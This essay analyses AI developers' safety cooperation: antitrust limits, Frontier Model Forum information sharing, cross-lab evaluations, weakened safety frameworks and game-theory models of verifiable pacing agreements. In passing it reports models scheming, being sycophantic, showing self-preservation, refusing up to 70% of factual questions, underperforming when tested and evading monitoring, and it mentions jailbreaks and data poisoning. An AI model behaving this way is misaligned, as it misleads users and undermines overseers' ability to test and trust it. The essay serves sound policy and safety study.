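American antitrust agencies used to say they would normally not challenge a survey of health care prices or costs if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each figure also had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this policy in 2023, and forecasts of power demand could not have met the age requirement anyway, because they concern the future. The Justice Department also sued the data company Agri Stats that year, alleging that its detailed reports helped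 meat processors restrain competition, so using an intermediary does not rule out a legal challenge. A careful data holder would give site-level plans only to the utilities and grid operators that need them, and publish totals for regions large enough to hide each developer's plans.

Exchanging site-level plans directly is riskier, although courts generally judge exchanges of information by their effects rather than condemning them outright. For example, OpenAI could learn that Google intended to expand in Ohio in 2029 and decide to build elsewhere, leaving Google with less competition for land and power. Each company might also build less if it saw that its rivals were building less. If the companies then divided regions between them, a court could treat that as a per se violation. Developers seem to have little need to take these risks, because planners can remove duplicate requests without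 showing one company's plans to another.

A joint limit on releases carries the highest risk. The companies could improve their position by confining it to one dangerous capability, setting a short time limit and letting an independent auditor decide when it starts and ends. Those terms might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the companies would still be agreeing to withhold products and would need to explain how this benefits competition. Developers who want a binding limit would be much safer under a new statute, or at least with formal approval under an existing one.

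### Europe and the United Kingdom

Even with an American exemption, companies that sell their models abroad would have to comply with competition law there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million under this article. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal requirement, although all three had the technology to exceed it. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

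That case could count against AI companies because it concerned a limit on technical progress rather than on prices. But the carmakers were holding back a safeguard, whereas Amodei wants to hold back capabilities so that safeguards can catch up. EU law also allows any restriction that the companies can prove improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Proving all this would be difficult for a general slowdown but perhaps possible for a short pause after a failed test.

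British law contains nearly the same prohibition and the same defence, but ministers can make exceptions more quickly. They can exclude an agreement from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as they did in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. Since 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority has offered companies informal advice on environmental agreements, and it has said it would not fine those that consulted it and followed its advice. It could make the same offer for agreements on AI safety, but it could not protect the companies from the Commission or an American court.

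## What AI developers' cooperation has delivered so far

Developers have mostly tried the forms of cooperation that carry the least legal risk, such as warnings, joint research and common tests. They have also made promises to governments about how each will run its own safety work, and several companies have since weakened their policies.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Most joint work on safeguards runs through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still its only members in May 2026, which left out xAI and every Chinese developer. The Forum's *Membership* requires a company to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale and to have a proven commitment to safety.

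Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum and members' representatives sit on its board, according to the forum's *Our mission*. This arrangement suits confidential exchanges among companies, but the forum is unlikely to publicly criticise any of the six companies it depends on for income.

The forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The 2025 figure equals $500,000 per member, while Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

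The forum's research grants have produced a test that some outsiders can use. The forum manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which its founding members and several philanthropists support. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. The test is available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biological safety.

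### What the members tell one another

The members' agreement of March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which is the planting of harmful material in training data. A member that reports a threat might pass on the technical traces of an attack or what it knows about the attacker. The capabilities of concern include skill with biological weapons, skill at hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

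The Frontier Model Forum had tried a simpler form of information-sharing before the agreement. It helped Anthropic notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and did the same for OpenAI's published reports on threats, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members now have a confidential channel, though the forum has described only in outline how a report moves through it. The rules on what recipients may do with a report are clearer. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. For example, if OpenAI reported a jailbreak that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen, Google could try it on Gemini, add it to its tests and train Gemini to refuse, but it could not use the report to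 make Gemini better at biology.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information voluntarily. In February 2026, the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity, and it planned a pilot with developers outside the forum. In May, the forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

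The forum did not say how many reports members had sent, how quickly they sent them or what anyone had fixed. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether members use the channel often or only a few times a year. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, but a yearly count of reports or the typical time to a fix would reveal little of use to them.

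The forum's examples are also mostly about flaws and defences. None is a warning about what an unreleased model can do. Coordinated pausing needs that kind of warning, and the sender has the most to lose from giving it. The summer of 2026 would be a good test of the channel. By August every major AI lab had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and an early warning from one company could have prompted the others to check their test environments. The forum's February and May updates came too early to show whether any company sent one.

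### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run. Access was otherwise modest, since OpenAI reached Claude through a public interface and each company tested only models the other had already released.

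OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- *Conflicting instructions.* Claude was good at keeping to its original instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 kept a password secret every time.
- *Jailbreaks.* Claude resisted them less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.
- *False statements.* Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests. The two OpenAI models refused less often but made more things up.
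- *Scheming.* In tests that tempted models to deceive, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Letting a model reason before it answered did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini performed in line with its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic's tests had shown room for improvement in its models, and said GPT-5, which it had since launched, was less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse.

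The comparisons between the companies are rough. For one test, OpenAI used prompts that its testers had developed against its own models, which probably favoured Claude. The exercise was more useful for showing each company how its models performed on unfamiliar tests. OpenAI found it fairly easy to run, and it put no product launch at risk. Testing each other's unreleased models would have shown more about how willing the two companies were to cooperate.

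The arrangement depended on goodwill, and there was little of it that August. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety evaluations but did not say whether OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI did not restrict Anthropic's access in return.

### Cooperation against copying

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to help one another detect Chinese competitors that were copying their models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model and trains another on the answers. In Senate testimony that month, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described the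 most detailed report, in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a single account might not stand out. Companies that compare suspicious accounts are more likely to see the pattern, and when one of them blocks a copier, the copier can't move to another as easily.

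Commercial interest probably explains much of why this cooperation came easily. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of value by sending a warning, through staff time and what the warning reveals about its systems. If the warning is about a jailbreak in a rival's model, the sender bears that loss unless the rival later returns the favour. If it is about a copier that would compete with both companies, blocking the copier at the rival might be worth 2 units to the sender, a net gain of 1 even if the rival never sends anything back. Companies therefore need very little trust to share warnings about copiers.

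Safety is also a reason to prevent copying, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies had a commercial reason as well, so the episode is little evidence of what they would do if safety cost them money. The same difficulty arises with open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Amodei is right that a developer cannot withdraw an open model or update its safeguards, but this argument also favours his company.

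### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

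On average, the companies met 53% of the items. OpenAI met the most, with 25 out of 30, and Apple the fewest, with 4. The forum's six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but membership may not have caused the difference. The forum looks for companies with a record of safety work, and all six had been among the first to sign.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. (Wang and colleagues also report 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies are consistent with 17%.) The low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since a company may have good security but prefer not to describe it.

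The items on sharing information show that joining a body is much easier than using it. All 16 companies belonged to a forum because they had joined a consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, but only nine had published evidence of sharing information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing with the government. These scores predate the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, so some might now be higher.

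At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by agreeing to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields. This resembles a joint limit, except that each company sets its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies joined later.

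The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise. By the end of the year, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

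*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The table compares these scores with those for the White House commitments.

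| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The columns differ mostly because the two teams used different methods. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate public evidence that a company had taken a step, while Stelling and colleagues wanted firm and detailed commitments. Neither team could see what the companies did in private. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

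Nine of the 12 frameworks contained no process for finding unforeseen kinds of risk. Plans to keep control of a dangerous model had a median score of 6%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which undermines the central promise made at Seoul. If a company calls "severe" harm intolerable but never says how it would measure severity, nobody else can tell when it has to stop.

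### Commitments that companies weakened

Anthropic's framework scored highest, but Stelling and colleagues assessed a version that the company has since replaced. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 (24 February 2026).

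Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to provide the safeguards the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

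The policy's argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The developer that paused would be in company A's position when it alone is careful. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this argument, since it gains commercially from accepting it, and any of its rivals could make the same argument. But the change is good evidence that a promise to pause alone is hard to keep, because it came from a company that had been unusually willing to make one.

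The old policy did lead Anthropic to take some less demanding steps. Anthropic built filters that block content about chemical and biological weapons, and switched on the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires public risk reports every three to six months and sets non-binding safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

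Other companies explained themselves less. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft framework from February 2025 with the final version from August. The draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version contained neither. xAI released Grok 4 between the two versions, and the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI did not publish the usual report on the model's test results with the release, though it had promised one in its framework.

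Google DeepMind made its definitions less precise. Its earlier framework would have flagged a model that could, for example, double the rate of progress in AI research compared with 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress. It also let the company consider how much risk a model added beyond what competitors' models already posed. Meta's framework and Anthropic's old one had similar provisions. Each provision is reasonable for a single company, but together they mean that when one developer lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking a promise.

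OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*. It announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models and would no longer test for mass manipulation under the framework before release. A day earlier, it had launched GPT-4.1 without first publishing a safety report.

### What has worked and what exists only on paper

Developers have cooperated most successfully when they had to give up little or when helping a rival also helped them. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their 2025 exercise, and biosafety researchers can use the virology test. The exchanges about jailbreaks and copying have probably done some good.

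Common standards are starting to appear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a system that rates a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared the system to CVSS, the standard way of scoring software flaws. Companies that agree on a rating can agree on what to repair first, though the framework doesn't oblige them to repair anything. The forum is still testing whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

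Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan is based on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. But FINRA answers to a government agency. An authority that answered only to its members would have trouble punishing a member that would rather leave than accept the penalty.

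Cooperation has produced almost no limits on development beyond written promises. The Seoul promise not to exceed intolerable risks is the closest developers have come, but its thresholds are too vague to enforce. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some work and that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners, but these were decisions about their own products.

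Public evidence cannot show how well companies protect their model weights, or whether they would have behaved differently without their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment soon after making it, and say what changed as a result. The 2023 commitments required no such report, but the White House accord of 2026 calls for outside auditors. These auditors, or the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, could check whether a company that receives a warning from a rival fixes the problem, which the forum has not disclosed.

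## Whether an agreement on pace could be checked and could survive outsiders

A developer that agreed to slow down would want to know that its rivals had slowed down too, and that nobody outside the agreement was about to overtake them all. In the single-round game between companies A and B, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a promise to slow down gives little assurance on its own. But developers compete again with every new model, and if a company cheats now, its rival may respond by racing later.

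### How repetition can sustain an agreement

Suppose A and B repeat the same round indefinitely. Each gets 3 when both are careful and 1 when both race, and a company that races against a careful rival gets 5. Each company is careful until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. Let *d* be the weight a company puts on the next round relative to the current one. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 today.

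A company that stays careful gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*). A company that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that care is at least as good when:

3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or *d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If the rival needs three rounds to detect cheating, the cheat gets 5 three times before the payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes:

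3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*³) + *d*³, or *d*³ ≥ 0.5, which means *d* must be at least about 0.79

A company with a weight *d* of 0.9 would keep to the agreement if cheating stayed hidden for up to six rounds, but not for seven. This weight also falls if the contest might end soon. If there is a 20% chance in each round that somebody gains a decisive lead, *d* drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and the company would keep to the agreement only if cheating stayed hidden for no more than two rounds.

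Repetition makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. If each company expects the other to race, neither gains by being careful alone. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm would end an agreement that nobody had broken. The model also starts every round afresh, whereas a company that cheated in reality would keep its lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies in a contest where a lead lasts. Each company chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. A company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do. Whenever the leading models are ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this risk is low enough, they race and cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable,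 because a leader does better by slowing down even against a rival that never does. In between, either racing or a slower pace can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader would lose only about 1.5% of its expected profits by slowing down for a while against a rival that keeps racing, but that is enough to make it race too.

Secrecy makes a slower pace harder to sustain. When the risk is in the middle range and companies can hide new models until release, the agreement holds only if the delay before a rival sees them is short enough. With the profit, discount and safety figures from the same example, and a constant risk whenever models are ahead of safety, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long, so companies that fear disaster more can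 accept slower checks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay before rivals see new models by tracking them before release.

The companies in this model agree on how large the risk is, but real companies may not. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely has reason to race even if evaluators would catch it immediately. Safety research in the model also advances at the same rate whatever the companies build, although Amodei argues that researchers could learn little about the main dangers until AI models became capable enough to show them.

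### What rivals should know about one another

Better checking usually gives rivals more information about each other, which can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI, so choosing less safety helps a team win. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

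Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ* / (*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ* / (*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

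The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1.

| What teams know | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually raise the risk here because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. But adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. With five teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to 45% when every team knows every team's capability.

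Information about teams' capabilities is harmful when the leaders are close. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

This result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows for luck. Rivals who learn they are close may still cut corners, but rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. When small leads matter less, the second effect can outweigh the first and make openness safer.

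Neither model includes an agreement whose compliance has to be checked. Developers in an agreement need to know whether their rivals are keeping to it, which is different from knowing who is ahead. An evaluator could support cooperation by reporting breaches without publishing each company's position, which would withhold some of the information that makes a close race worse.

### What evaluators could measure

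An agreement could limit training computation, which requires chips that can be counted, but such a limit might miss capable models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, although he still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

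If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (an invented rate), a developer that froze its training computation could, after two years, train a model that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The rate may also rise. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

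When training takes less computation, more developers can also reach the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called Kaplan's figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that the figure covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more computation. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed some models that Anthropic says advanced the frontier.

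A limit could instead apply to what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) favours using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way). In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki proposes that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. If companies agreed on such a limit, it would carry the legal risk of a joint limit.

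Loss does seem to reflect changes of pace. OpenAI published figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Companies' loss figures are hard to compare because their models split text differently into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, a model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, while one that splits it into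 125 has a loss of 0.8. An evaluator could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on the same passage, but would have to keep the passage out of every company's training data.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) (in Chinese) sets out three more serious objections from Kaplan. One is that loss does not capture progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

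He also thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable but would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They think a limit on loss would help but would work better as part of a wider system.

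Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He would therefore also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Capability tests are the most direct of these measures, but a developer may not have tried hard to get the best performance from its model, and the model may underperform when it detects a test. Research automation is closer to the danger that worries Amodei. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs,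 how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its computing power. These measures are difficult to interpret, as METR found when it examined research automation at Anthropic. For example, a model might write most of a company's code but still depend on people to choose the experiments.

A waiting period is easier to check. Parekh reports that Anthropic keeps a new frontier model from working on its successor for 14 days, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An evaluator with access to internal systems needs only the date when the model was ready and a record of where it ran. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. METR could confirm both delays, but that wouldn't show whether the company had made faster progress with its older models in the meantime.

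The most developed proposal concerns how companies divide their computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, including how long it ran, who started it and which model and data it used. Auditors would check the logs and classify the jobs, and the public would see what share of computing went to making models more capable. In an illustration, that share falls from 66% without pacing to 20% with it, while customers get 51% of the computing.

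Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported using 20% to make its models more capable could really be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admitted. An error that large might be acceptable in an agreement to slow down substantially, but not in one that required only a small reduction.

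### What an electricity meter can show

Electricity use has an advantage over the other measures because an outside party, the utility, already meters large sites. A developer would find it hard to hide a campus that draws a gigawatt. The meter reading also puts a rough ceiling on how much computing the site can do. Such readings would be useful for enforcing an agreement not to build new campuses, or for checking sites in countries whose governments will not let evaluators in.

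But a meter reading cannot show whether electricity is going to a training run or a chatbot. A training run of 10²⁶ operations might use chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of cooling. These figures are roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

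69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 97 gigawatt-hours

The 1 GW campus described earlier, running at 80% of capacity, would use that much electricity in about five days. Spread over three months, the run would need an average of 45 megawatts, below the 50-megawatt threshold in New York's moratorium. The campus could supply this by moving about 6% of its computing from customers to training, and its electricity use would hardly change.

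The pattern of electricity use reveals a little more, since training draws power less evenly than inference does. But a site can run both at once, and batteries can smooth its load. Automated AI research runs largely on inference, so its power use may look much like that of serving customers. There would also be false alarms, because a developer that had slowed down might use more electricity to serve more customers or run more models to monitor its agents.

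Better algorithms are an even bigger problem, because they let a developer train more capable models without using more power. In the repeated game, rivals could spot cheating years ahead if it required a new gigawatt campus, but they might never detect a developer that cheated by switching an existing campus from serving customers to research.

Electricity data would be more useful for checking a company's computing logs. If the logs accounted for 500 megawatts of chips and cooling at a site drawing 800, auditors would know to look for jobs missing from the logs. They would probably not notice a gap of 45 megawatts, since that could fall within the error in estimating how much power each job needs.

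### Agreements with rival governments

Evaluators inside American companies can't verify what happens in China. Amodei has described four levels of agreement that the United States might reach with rival governments, which Huamani and Chan list from easiest to hardest:

1. The governments ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users to produce them.
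2. They test models before release for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on models that can develop better versions of themselves.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or pause it.

The harder levels need more intrusive checks. A foreign government can test a released model to see whether it helps with biological weapons. To enforce a speed limit, it would need to know how a company uses its unreleased models, and a general slowdown would require good information about all of a country's AI research.

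Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts have also suggested a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. The comparison is more helpful for understanding motives than verification, because inspectors can count missiles, while a training run may need only 45 megawatts and a better algorithm needs no new equipment.

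By November, Amodei had ruled out the strictest version of the fourth level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on advanced technology. He also welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is only for sharing information, so it requires less of either country than the first of his levels.

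China's government might not want to slow down while the United States restricts its access to chips, but it also has reasons not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which examines competition to build artificial general intelligence, argues that the benefits of racing are smaller than its supporters think. A rival can use or threaten cyberattacks to stop a country from pulling far ahead, and very fast progress makes the developer more likely to lose control of its AI. Once these risks are counted, whether racing is the best choice depends on what the rival does, so trust and verification can change a government's decision. This requires both governments to take the loss of control seriously.

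### How much of their lead developers would spend

Some developers would stay outside any agreement, including Chinese companies and perhaps American ones that declined to join. Suppose an outsider takes *x* from each careful company's payoff in every round, but nothing from a company that races. Each company then gets 3 − *x* when all are careful, and must give the next round a weight of at least (2 + *x*) / 4 to keep to the agreement. At *x* = 1, this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At *x* = 2, it reaches 1, so only a company that gives the next round at least as much weight as the current one would keep to the agreement.

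American law could bind a domestic company that refused to join, but not Chinese developers. Anthropic describes them as "not far behind" in model intelligence and thinks a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. Still, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. The American lead may be larger than this, because the leading developers also have stronger unreleased models.

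A lead of a few months also represents more capability than it used to. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. At the new rate, a six-month lead amounts to nearly twice as many points on the index.

If outsiders continue at full speed, the members of an agreement lose a month of their lead for each extra month they gain for safety work. If members with a six-month lead (an invented figure) halved their speed of development, outsiders would catch up after a year, and the members would have gained six months for safety work. Gaining the extra year or two that Amodei wants would therefore require a lead of a year or two, or outsiders who also slowed down.

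Outsiders might slow down somewhat without agreeing to, because they learn from the leaders' research and copy their models. If a third of an outsider's progress depends on what the leaders do, halving the leaders' speed slows the outsider by a sixth. The outsider would then need 18 months to close a six-month lead, and the leaders would gain nine months of extra time.

Smaller delays are easier to tolerate, but they add up. If a 60-day wait held back three generations of models in a year, the members could lose up to six months of lead, though probably less, because people and older models would continue working during each wait.

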